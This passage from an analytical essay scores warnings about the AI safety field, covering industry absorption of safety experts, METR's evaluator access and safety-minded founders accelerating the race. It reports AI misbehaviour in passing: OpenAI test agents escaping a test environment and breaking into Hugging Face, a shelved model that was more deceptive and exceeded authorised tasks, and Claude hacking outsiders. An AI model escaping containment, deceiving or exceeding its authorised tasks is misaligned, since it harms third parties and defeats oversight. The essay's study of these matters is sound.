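| Hoop | The explanation stays in contention | The explanation is out | Safety experts depend on companies for jobs, money, models or permission to speak |
| Smoking gun | Very strong support | Usually little harm | A manager tells a safety team in writing to bury a finding that would delay a launch |
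| Doubly decisive | Very strong support, and the rivals are out | The explanation is out, and the rival stands | Full records show who decided every disputed launch, and why |

The labels are only a starting point, because some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney 2012) uses the example of Kerala, an Indian state where the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen thought that women had unusually high status. If they were right, women there should have had fairly high rates of literacy and survival, and they did. Few places in India could have passed that test at the time, so passing it was real support. The hoop test for absorption is much easier to pass. A few companies own the most capable models, so almost anyone who studies those models will depend on the companies in some way, whether or not absorption has happened.

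Smoking guns also vary in how much their absence weakens a claim. Another claim about Kerala was that its people ate too little. Widespread severe undernutrition would have proved it, and because that was common in India, its comparative rarity in Kerala counted heavily against the claim. Damning messages between managers and safety staff, however, rarely become public even where they exist, so failing to find one does little to weaken the critics' case.

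Mahoney adds that a hoop test or smoking-gun test is only as reliable as the general rule behind it. If the rule is doubtful, the test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. Most public evidence about AI companies supports only this weaker test, because nobody has established how often companies with independent-minded safety staff fire some of them, or how often companies with captive safety staff let them protest.

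### Odds and a worked example

Weak evidence can still add up, and a formula from probability theory, Bayes' rule, gives the way to add it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the warning is right divided by the probability that the rival explanation is right, both judged before the new evidence. Odds of 1 mean that the two seemed equally probable, or 50% each if there are no other explanations. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the warning is right, divided by its probability if the rival is right. To estimate these two probabilities, a scorer can suppose that the warning is right and judge how surprising the event would be, then do the same for the rival. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. If there are no other explanations, the probability that the warning is right is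 the posterior odds divided by the posterior odds plus one.

Fairfield and Charman would drop the four named tests because evidence differs in degree, which the likelihood ratio measures. They cite an example from the political scientist Andrew Bennett, in which a "smoking gun" had a probability of 0.2 under one explanation and 0.05 under the other. That ratio of 4 would raise a 50% probability to 80%, which is notable but far from proof. They suggest that decisive evidence should have a ratio of about 1,000.

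Fairfield and Charman's main example shows that such ratios are possible, and how much they depend on the rival explanation. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield argued that it did so because the president, during an election campaign, had challenged it to prove its professed concern about inequality. Government informants said that they had considered ending the subsidy several times before and had given up each time because the right resisted. One rival explanation was that Chile's party system encourages consensus. Because the same system had failed to produce consensus on the earlier occasions, Fairfield and Charman put the ratio at 1,000 in favour of Fairfield's explanation. Another rival explanation was that the rich had less at stake by 2005, and against that one the same testimony gave a ratio of only about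 2.

The strong version of absorption can go through the same calculation, with experts who keep their own judgement as the rival. All the probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The calculation starts from even odds and uses three events:

- A safety-minded founder starts another AI company.
- A company dismisses safety researchers after a dispute over contact with an outside evaluator, as OpenAI did in October 2026, according to one of the three researchers in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
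- More than 1,200 company employees publicly ask for a slowdown, as Boero (2026), in *Plus de 1 200 salariés d'OpenAI, Google et Anthropic veulent ralentir l'IA*, reported that July.

| Event | Probability if strong absorption is right | Probability if the rival is right | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability of strong absorption so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 | 50% |
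| New company | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Dismissals | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.4 | 71% |
| Petition | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 49% |

The new company is only weak evidence for the warning, although critics often cite such cases. Founders whose safety concerns had become a business plan would start companies, but so would independent-minded founders who thought careful people should build the technology. On these figures, the dismissals are twice as likely under absorption as without it, while the petition is slightly more than twice as likely without it. Although two of the three events favour the warning, together the three leave its probability almost unchanged.

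The result depends heavily on how one reads the petition. The figure of 0.2 is based on the assumption that employees whose companies controlled their public statements would seldom ask for a slowdown in such numbers. But the petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is milder than the headlines about it. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", and it does not ask any company to slow down now. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quoted approving statements from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed the petition, employees there needed little independence to sign it.

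A reader who finds this persuasive might raise the petition's probability under absorption from 0.2 to 0.4 and leave its probability under the rival hypothesis at 0.5. The ratio is then 0.8, the final odds are 1.92, and the probability of strong absorption rises to about 66%. A harsher critic could say that captive experts would produce exactly this kind of petition, one that does the companies no harm, and raise its probability under absorption to 0.6. The probability of strong absorption would then be about 74%. All three readers agree on what happened but disagree about whether signing took any independence. Better evidence, such as a petition that the companies opposed, could help resolve that disagreement.

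The dismissals need the same care. Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as evidence that a source made a statement, and asking how likely the source was to make it under each explanation. OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information. The company would probably have denied a safety motive whether or not it had one, so the denial should hardly change the odds. The researchers would also have had reason to blame the company's priorities whatever the motive was.

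Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each event adds new evidence. If a critic counts the dismissals three times, once for each researcher, the ratio of 2 becomes 8 and the final probability rises from 49% to 79%, even though OpenAI described a single investigation that led to all three departures. Fairfield and Charman avoided this mistake in the Chilean case by treating interviews with the former president and a finance official as one piece of evidence, since the two had presumably talked to each other.

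The petition and the dismissals are also connected, because both followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's test models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. ABC7 reported that the petition came a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape. OpenAI then brought in METR to investigate, and Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Counting the petition therefore already means accepting that this was an unusually tense year, in which a dispute over outside contact was more likely than usual under both explanations. If the two probabilities for the dismissals rose to 0.6 and 0.4, their ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5 and the final figure to about 42%.

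This sensitivity is the main argument against using numbers at all. Fairfield and Charman themselves warn of false precision, and say that when evidence points in different directions, small changes in the estimates can reverse the conclusion. The method also takes a lot of work. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. Other scholars have questioned whether the effort is worthwhile. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* with a much more favourable view of what the approach can do.

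For AI safety, the likelihoods are mostly guesses, so the arithmetic is more useful for finding where people disagree than for reaching a verdict. A final figure of 49% means that these three events, read in this way, do not distinguish between the two explanations. It is not a precise measurement of the chance of absorption. We cannot score the strong version of the warning on this evidence alone.

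### How tests after the fact go wrong

Anyone scoring these warnings in December 2026 already knows what happened, and this distorts the estimates. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), a study of past hopes for transplanting animal organs into humans, describes a common tendency to redefine earlier expectations to fit the outcome. The 0.5 for the dismissals may be an example, because a critic asked in 2022 how likely such an event was might have said 0.1. Hindsight does no harm if it inflates both probabilities in the same proportion, since their ratio stays the same, but people tend to find an event especially predictable under the explanation they already favour. Two precautions are to take the expectations from the dated text of the warning and to have someone who prefers the rival explanation estimate the probabilities under it.

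A scorer can make a vague warning testable by writing strong and weak versions of it, but the scorer has then written part of the prediction. The original author can fairly object to a strong version that nobody ever held. Metcalf and colleagues, for example, left the outcome open. If the strong version of their warning failed, that would refute people who later cited their work as proof that safety teams inside companies are useless, but not Metcalf and colleagues themselves.

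A scorer can also go wrong by counting only the events that fit a warning. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in *Thick Description*, recalls an old story about a peasant who shoots holes in a fence and then paints bull's-eyes around them. Critics of AI companies can make the same mistake by relying on the news, because a researcher's dismissal makes headlines while a launch that a safety team quietly delayed may never become public. Defenders of the companies can also be selective, for example by citing every safety paper that a company publishes. To avoid this, a scorer should choose a class of events in advance, such as all known disputes over whether to release a model, and count every case in it. Even then, the public record will leave out many cases that were handled quietly.

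The warning about races is harder to score, because testing whether safety-minded founders sped up AI development requires knowing how fast it would have gone without them, which nobody can observe. Google might have moved more slowly without OpenAI as a competitor, but other founders might have raised the same money a year later. Evidence about timing and records of what rivals said when they changed their plans both help, but they can usually show only that one company reacted to another, not how many months the whole industry gained. The verdict should therefore concern visible reactions and leave the total speed-up open unless the evidence for it is unusually good.

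Warnings can also change what they predict. If a funder had read *Democratising Risk* in 2021 and begun paying for public consultation as a result, the warning about politics would look less accurate. The race warning could instead make itself more accurate, since people who hear that a race is under way may join it. Brown and Michael treat such effects as normal in technology, where people use ideas about the future to raise money and coordinate work. But "they listened to us" is also a convenient excuse for a failed prediction, so it should count only if someone can show that the people concerned knew of the warning and changed what they did because of it.

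### The objection that STS does not forecast

Many STS scholars would object to scoring warnings against events. They interpret what people are doing and what it means to those people, and may feel that scoring treats their work as predictions they never made. In a classic defence of interpretive social science, Geertz wrote that theories of culture are not, strictly speaking, predictive. He compared the interpreter to a doctor, who "doesn't predict measles" but decides that someone has them. Brown and Michael make a similar point about technology. They want scholars to study how people use talk of the future in the present, rather than try to look into the future themselves. A scholar can study why engineers expect superhuman AI without having any opinion about when it will arrive.

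This is a good objection to some tests. If Ahmed and colleagues accurately described the AI safety community's forums and prize competitions in 2024, later changes in the community do not make that description wrong. Similarly, an interpretation of what "safety" meant to people at a conference does not fail because they later do something unexpected. Such work makes no claim about later events, so scoring it as a forecast would be a mistake.

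Geertz still thought that interpretations could be tested. On the same pages he complained that interpretive work tends to escape systematic assessment, and said that a theory must survive "realities to come" as well as fit the past. The comparison with medicine leads to the same conclusion. A diagnosis of measles implies a good deal about the next two weeks, and if the patient never develops a rash, a colleague may reasonably doubt it. Brown and Michael also go further than their slogan suggests by offering a model of how expectations "will predictably vary" with the novelty of a technology and with people's closeness to the research.

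Critics of the AI safety community have usually made claims that later events can test. If companies are working to neutralise their critics, or if experts who ignore politics misjudge dangers, there should be evidence of it in later years. Many critics also use their diagnosis to advise governments on whom to consult and donors on what to fund, and this advice is good only if the process they describe continues. Geertz noted that interpretive theories are seldom refuted outright and more often become strained as new cases come up. A warning about the AI safety community can fail in the same gradual way if its supporters need a new excuse for each event that does not fit.

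## Did industry absorb the safety experts?

AI companies can make safety experts dependent on them by employing them, funding their organisations, steering their research or controlling what they may say. The weak version of the warning requires that this dependence has visibly changed some of the experts' work. The strong version requires that most of them defer to company interests when money or a launch is at stake. The rival explanation is that experts join companies for access to the models and keep their own judgement.

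### Jobs

Most people who work on AI safety seem to work outside the frontier companies. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists the organisations in the field and estimates how many full-time staff each had. Its estimates add up to about 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Of the 2025 total, some 600 did technical research and the other 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. About one in seven of the technical researchers worked at Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) or Meta (5). The companies employed only 20 or 30 of the non-technical staff.

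The company figures are probably much too low. McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at one university centre replied that it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed, and websites are an even poorer guide to staffing at a company with thousands of employees. But if the four companies had four times as many technical safety staff as McAleese estimated, and every other entry was right, their share would be about 40%, still less than a majority.

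The training programmes show a similar pattern. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships. About 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Around 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Clay gave no figure for those on the safety teams, which is the figure that matters most here. People who have left the field may be less likely to mention a safety fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety.

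MATS, the largest of the nine, also puts its share at about 80%, out of 446 fellows over four years (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*). An earlier survey of its alumni, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found only three people working on AI capabilities, two of them at Anthropic. The companies have a wider influence through mentoring, because MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from non-profits and government. A fellow who never takes a company job may still learn from a company employee which problems are worth working on.

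### Money

Charitable funders gave money to AI companies long before money from those companies went to charity. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the grant announcement that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advisers to it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic.

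The grant was meant to influence a company, which is the reverse of absorption, and it partly succeeded. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the OpenAI board in 2021 and was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, Altman returned, and Toner left the board. The safety community had gained votes on OpenAI's board, but they gave it little power once the staff and investors sided with Altman.

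By then some of the community's donors also owned part of a frontier company. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds much safety work, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in 2022. Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the main funders of Coefficient Giving are also investors in Anthropic, and that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

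Gyges criticises METR, which refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges values that access at millions of dollars. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. The facts about money and marriage establish a conflict of interest that an accounting firm would probably have to avoid, but they don't show that the conflict changed anything METR wrote. There seems to be no public case of donors cutting off a group because it had criticised Anthropic, which would be much stronger evidence.

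The financial ties may soon matter more. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange in which Dario Amodei listed a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund among the company's good deeds. If that means 5% of the whole company, and if Gyges is roughly right to call Anthropic a trillion-dollar business, the fund holds something like $50 billion, about 200 times what Coefficient Giving has granted in the field since January 2024. If even a small part of the fund went to AI safety, Anthropic's share price would strongly influence the field's budget.

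### Research topics

The best data on research topics come from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 corporate and 795 academic, and sorted them into eight topics. In most comparisons they split the credit for each paper by its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half for OpenAI.

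The companies published less than the six universities, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities did. The companies worked mostly on alignment and on testing models, usually before release. Research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on risks from products already in use, such as misinformation, medical advice, persuasion and invented facts, and found that only 4% of corporate papers dealt with any of these. They concluded that business incentives increasingly shape what the companies study.

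That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The academic figure was 6%, and universities have no chatbot revenue to protect. Universities also published more than twice as many papers, so the raw gaps can mislead. Companies published 6 papers on persuasion, flattery and similar effects on users, and universities published 16, which is about the same share of each group's output. On factual and coding errors, companies published 24 papers and universities 28, so the subject made up about twice as large a share of the companies' output. The gaps on misinformation (8 papers against 53) and medicine (9 against 53) are too wide for the difference in total output to explain. The academic figure may be low partly because only the companies have records of how people use their products, which is the dependence Whittaker described in 2021.

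The method's weaknesses could move the figures in either direction. Strauss and colleagues looked for keywords in titles and abstracts, so a paper on teenagers who fall in love with chatbots would not count unless it used one of the chosen words. They also missed an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations and did not collect papers from Meta's website. Published papers also can't show what a company investigated privately. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, perhaps because the company wanted to keep results from competitors.

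It is also unclear whether companies or safety researchers' existing views led to the focus on alignment. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that locates the danger in the model itself. Yet the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried about that danger long before companies had such models to sell. A safety researcher who cared only about catastrophe would probably have picked the same topics as one who cared only about the employer, particularly since some alignment research also improved products. The pattern therefore does little to show whether industry absorbed the researchers or they already held these priorities. A better test would be to follow individual researchers and see whether they changed topics after joining a company, which a count of papers by institution cannot show.

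### Permission to speak

The clearest evidence of company control concerns speech, and nearly all of it comes from OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

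Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that documents granting the company power over that equity carried his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published a letter asking the companies not to use such agreements to suppress concerns about risk.

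OpenAI used these terms for departing staff in general, so they may have just been aggressive legal drafting. Whatever the motive, they affected safety experts. Until May 2024, a former OpenAI employee's silence did not show that the person had nothing to say. But the arrangement collapsed within days of becoming public, largely because one safety researcher refused to sign.

OpenAI disbanded three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In July 2023 it had set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported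 that the team never received the promised share. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team that advised on its readiness for very advanced AI. That team's head, Miles Brundage, left the company, partly for more freedom to publish. The third team, mission alignment, lasted until February 2026.

Companies reorganise all the time, and OpenAI moved many of these people to other teams. If Fortune's sources were right, the missing computing power is harder to dismiss than the reorganisation, because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific amount. Metcalf and colleagues had described ethics staff who felt they could propose only what would not hurt revenue. Leike's complaint was somewhat different. His team had proposed a costly programme and the company had publicly agreed to it, but the team then could not get the resources it had been promised.

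The most recent case is OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that the company's statements about their firing had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged it to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

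OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It gave no further details, but said its work required a high degree of trust. According to Korbak, the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An outsider cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the rules said. But in both accounts, the company decides what its safety researchers may share with outsiders and can fire them over what they share. That is enough to support the weak version. The strong version would hold only if OpenAI had used the rules as a pretext, which the public record does not show.

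### Evaluators who need access

METR is a good test of the warning because it depends on companies for access but not for salaries. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, some with close friends at AI companies, and shares a building with staff from those companies. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, which no bank can do to its regulator. If Gyges is right, METR is likely to avoid conclusions that would annoy Anthropic.

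METR has criticized Anthropic several times in 2026. Anthropic's February risk report argued that there was very little danger of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's reviewers did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which gave them a lower opinion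 of its monitoring than the published evidence would have.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they had changed none of their conclusions in the process. This is fairly good evidence of independence. An unused veto can still influence a review if reviewers soften their draft in advance, but "far from adequate" does not read like softened language.

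METR also kept its access after the February criticism. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff office space, company hardware and much the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese news article that Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

The next publications showed the limits of this arrangement. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, so it is unclear whether METR's review changed Anthropic's mind. A companion piece, METR's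 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could still state their main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable safety reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same thing and black out more or less the same paragraphs. The redactions therefore reveal little about Anthropic's motives, but they do limit what METR can offer the public. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) that evaluators should publish their evidence so that outside scientists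 can form their own views and spot an evaluator who is too friendly. Readers of the November assessment mostly had to take METR's word.

Working with several companies may reduce METR's dependence on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. However, METR has not yet had to announce before a launch that the risk was high, and nobody knows how a company would treat an evaluator who did. In both its October and November reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the current risk was low.

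### When safety staff win

Safety staff inside the companies have sometimes prevailed. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

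The strong version makes an event like this unlikely, since safety tests decided whether a product would launch. The event would be better evidence against that version if the model's faults had been harmless to customers. A business that buys an AI agent does not want one that lies or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face affair, so commercial caution would have favored the same decision. The event is still evidence against the cruder claim that safety tests at AI companies are only for show.

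Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

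The report is good evidence that experts inside the companies still think for themselves, because they would not be having this argument if their employers had taken over their judgement. It is weaker evidence that they have much power. Their doubts have not yet been shown to determine any decisions, and a person can think that training should stop while being paid to help with it.

The warning, which treats experts and their employers as separate, is also hard to apply to Anthropic because several of its leaders are safety experts themselves. Amodei is an expert, an employer and a large shareholder. In the exchange that Mowshowitz published, Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety advocacy, listed signs that Anthropic had lost its way. One was a new version of its safety policy, which dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under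 control. Another was a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

Amodei defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and agreed that the letter could have been handled better. He gave his own list of decisions that had cost the company money, including strong filters against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model. Both lists contain real decisions by the same people. If commercial success has gradually changed what Amodei thinks safety requires, that would be absorption even if no manager ordered it, and it would look the same as changing his mind for good reasons.

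### Do researchers simply follow the models?

The rival explanation is clearly partly right. Companies hold the strongest models and the records of how people use them, and Cotra writes that scientists outside the industry struggle to take part in discussions of safety standards because they know so much less. Leike's career also fits this explanation. After complaining about a shortage of computing power at OpenAI, he moved to Anthropic, another company with frontier models, rather than to a university or a non-profit.

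But the rival explanation is hard to distinguish from the warning itself as an account of where people work. Whittaker argued that researchers would become dependent on companies because the companies owned the computers. Someone who joins OpenAI for its models fits both explanations, which differ only over what happens when the researcher wants something that the company does not. The alumni figures also count against the rival explanation. If good safety work were possible only inside a frontier company, ambitious young researchers would presumably not be going mostly to non-profits. Kokotajlo went on to run a small forecasting group, which needs no unreleased models, and METR's staff have access to such models without working for the companies that make them.

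Cotra also points to a difference in incentives that the rival explanation leaves out. Outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but they stand to gain much less than company employees do from moving fast. Researchers may well join for the computers and still have most of their savings in company shares after a few years, which would give them a financial interest in speed whatever their original motive.

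### Scoring the two versions

Events support the weak version of the claim. Some safety experts depend on AI companies, and this has changed what they can say and publish. OpenAI restricted them through its exit agreements until 2024 and through its rules on outside contact in 2026. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say, even though METR is not on its payroll. The rival explanation predicts the dependence but not the restrictions on speech.

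The evidence does not support the strong claim that industry absorbed most safety experts. On the available counts, the majority do not work for frontier companies, and the best-known outside evaluator has repeatedly published criticism that its host could have blocked. Funding is the least certain part of this judgement, because donors who own shares in Anthropic could influence the majority without employing them. So far there is evidence that these donors have the opportunity to do this, but no evidence that they have used it.

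We cannot tell whether the strong version is true of the minority of safety experts inside the companies. The missing computing power and the dismissals count for it, and the shelved model and the open dissent count against it, but each has a plausible innocent or commercial explanation. To settle the question, the companies would have to disclose what their safety teams asked for before each major launch and what they got. The warning about absorption is partly borne out, since the evidence supports the weak version but not the strong one.

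## Did safety-minded people speed up the race between companies?

Critics argue that the safety experts who founded AI companies, and the researchers who worked for them, sped up the race they feared. The weak version of this warning is that safety-minded people visibly caused rival companies to move faster or take fewer precautions. The strong version is that safety-minded people were a main cause of the race, and that without them dangerous capabilities would be arriving years later. The rival explanation is that cheaper computing power and the hope of profit would have produced much the same race without them.

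Cremer and Kemp came closest to predicting that safety-minded people would speed up the race. They wrote in December 2021, so only later events can count in scoring their prediction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded before then, and GPT-3, the language model ChatGPT was developed from, had already been released, but these earlier events help to explain how concern about safety could contribute to a race.

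### Why the founders started companies

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that safety proponents had started the best AI companies for safety-related reasons. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2008. Alexander guessed that DeepMind's founders had hoped to gather the best researchers under careful leaders, who could then take their time. OpenAI's founders could not give that reason, because a second company would end DeepMind's chance to work without a competitor.

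Altman explained his reasoning to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email, which became public when Musk sued OpenAI. He thought people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Cremer and Kemp criticised this kind of reasoning in 2021.

Dario Amodei reasoned similarly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he recalls wondering whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the size of the danger depended on how people built AI, and that this mattered enormously in a world where many could build it.

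| Company | Announced | Main rival at the time | Safety reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | None | Careful people would lead the field (Alexander's guess) |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Google DeepMind | A leading laboratory should put everyone's good before its own interest |
| Anthropic | May 2021 | OpenAI | Former OpenAI staff wanted a company more committed to safety |
| xAI | July 2023 | OpenAI and Google | Musk thought that a "maximally curious" AI would want to keep humanity around |
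| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI | A company without products could resist commercial pressure |

Every company in the table after DeepMind was founded partly in response to an existing one. The founders' complaints were often reasonable, but each new company gave the others another competitor. Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023 and announced xAI that July. Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, started Safe Superintelligence a month after leaving. The company planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and raised $1 billion within three months.

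Researchers in the community had already studied this danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams that can each skimp on safety to finish first. The risk of disaster could increase if there were more teams, if they were more hostile to one another, or if they had better information about one another's progress.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. This was a possible remedy for the race, but OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps the most likely candidate for such help, have remained competitors.

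### Training from human feedback

Safety experts' research may have sped up the race as much as the companies they founded did. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers drove most of the main steps towards the modern chatbot while describing them as safety work. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he saw some of these events himself.

One of the steps was reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. People then compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model practises writing answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model gives each answer a score, r, and estimates the chance that a person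 will prefer answer A to answer B as:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Paul Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues showed in 2017 that the method could work with a practical amount of human effort. It appealed to safety researchers because nobody can write down everything people want, but people can often recognise a good answer. The same training also turns a text predictor into an assistant that does what customers ask, so a product manager could want it too.

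Amodei also led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. According to Ngo, he argued partly that alignment research needed stronger models, because a model couldn't learn much from people's feedback until it understood them well enough to discuss their values. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI and that another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, supported it. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), an essay by a long-standing effective altruist, cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of the same decision, in which many OpenAI researchers doubted that the plan would work and some wanted to scale up more gradually.

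Irving then moved to DeepMind, where senior scientists had paid little attention to language models. They expected intelligence to come from agents that learned in games and simulated worlds. Irving argued that language already contained much of what people know about the world. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2 but could not say so openly. In 2020 Irving and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained from human feedback. This is a fairly clear case of a safety researcher leading one company to respond to another, although it came too early to count towards the score.

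At OpenAI, alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. John Schulman, who ran the project, suggested that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Leo Gao, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI at the time, replied to Ngo that he had thought the honesty argument was obviously weak and had told the people involved.

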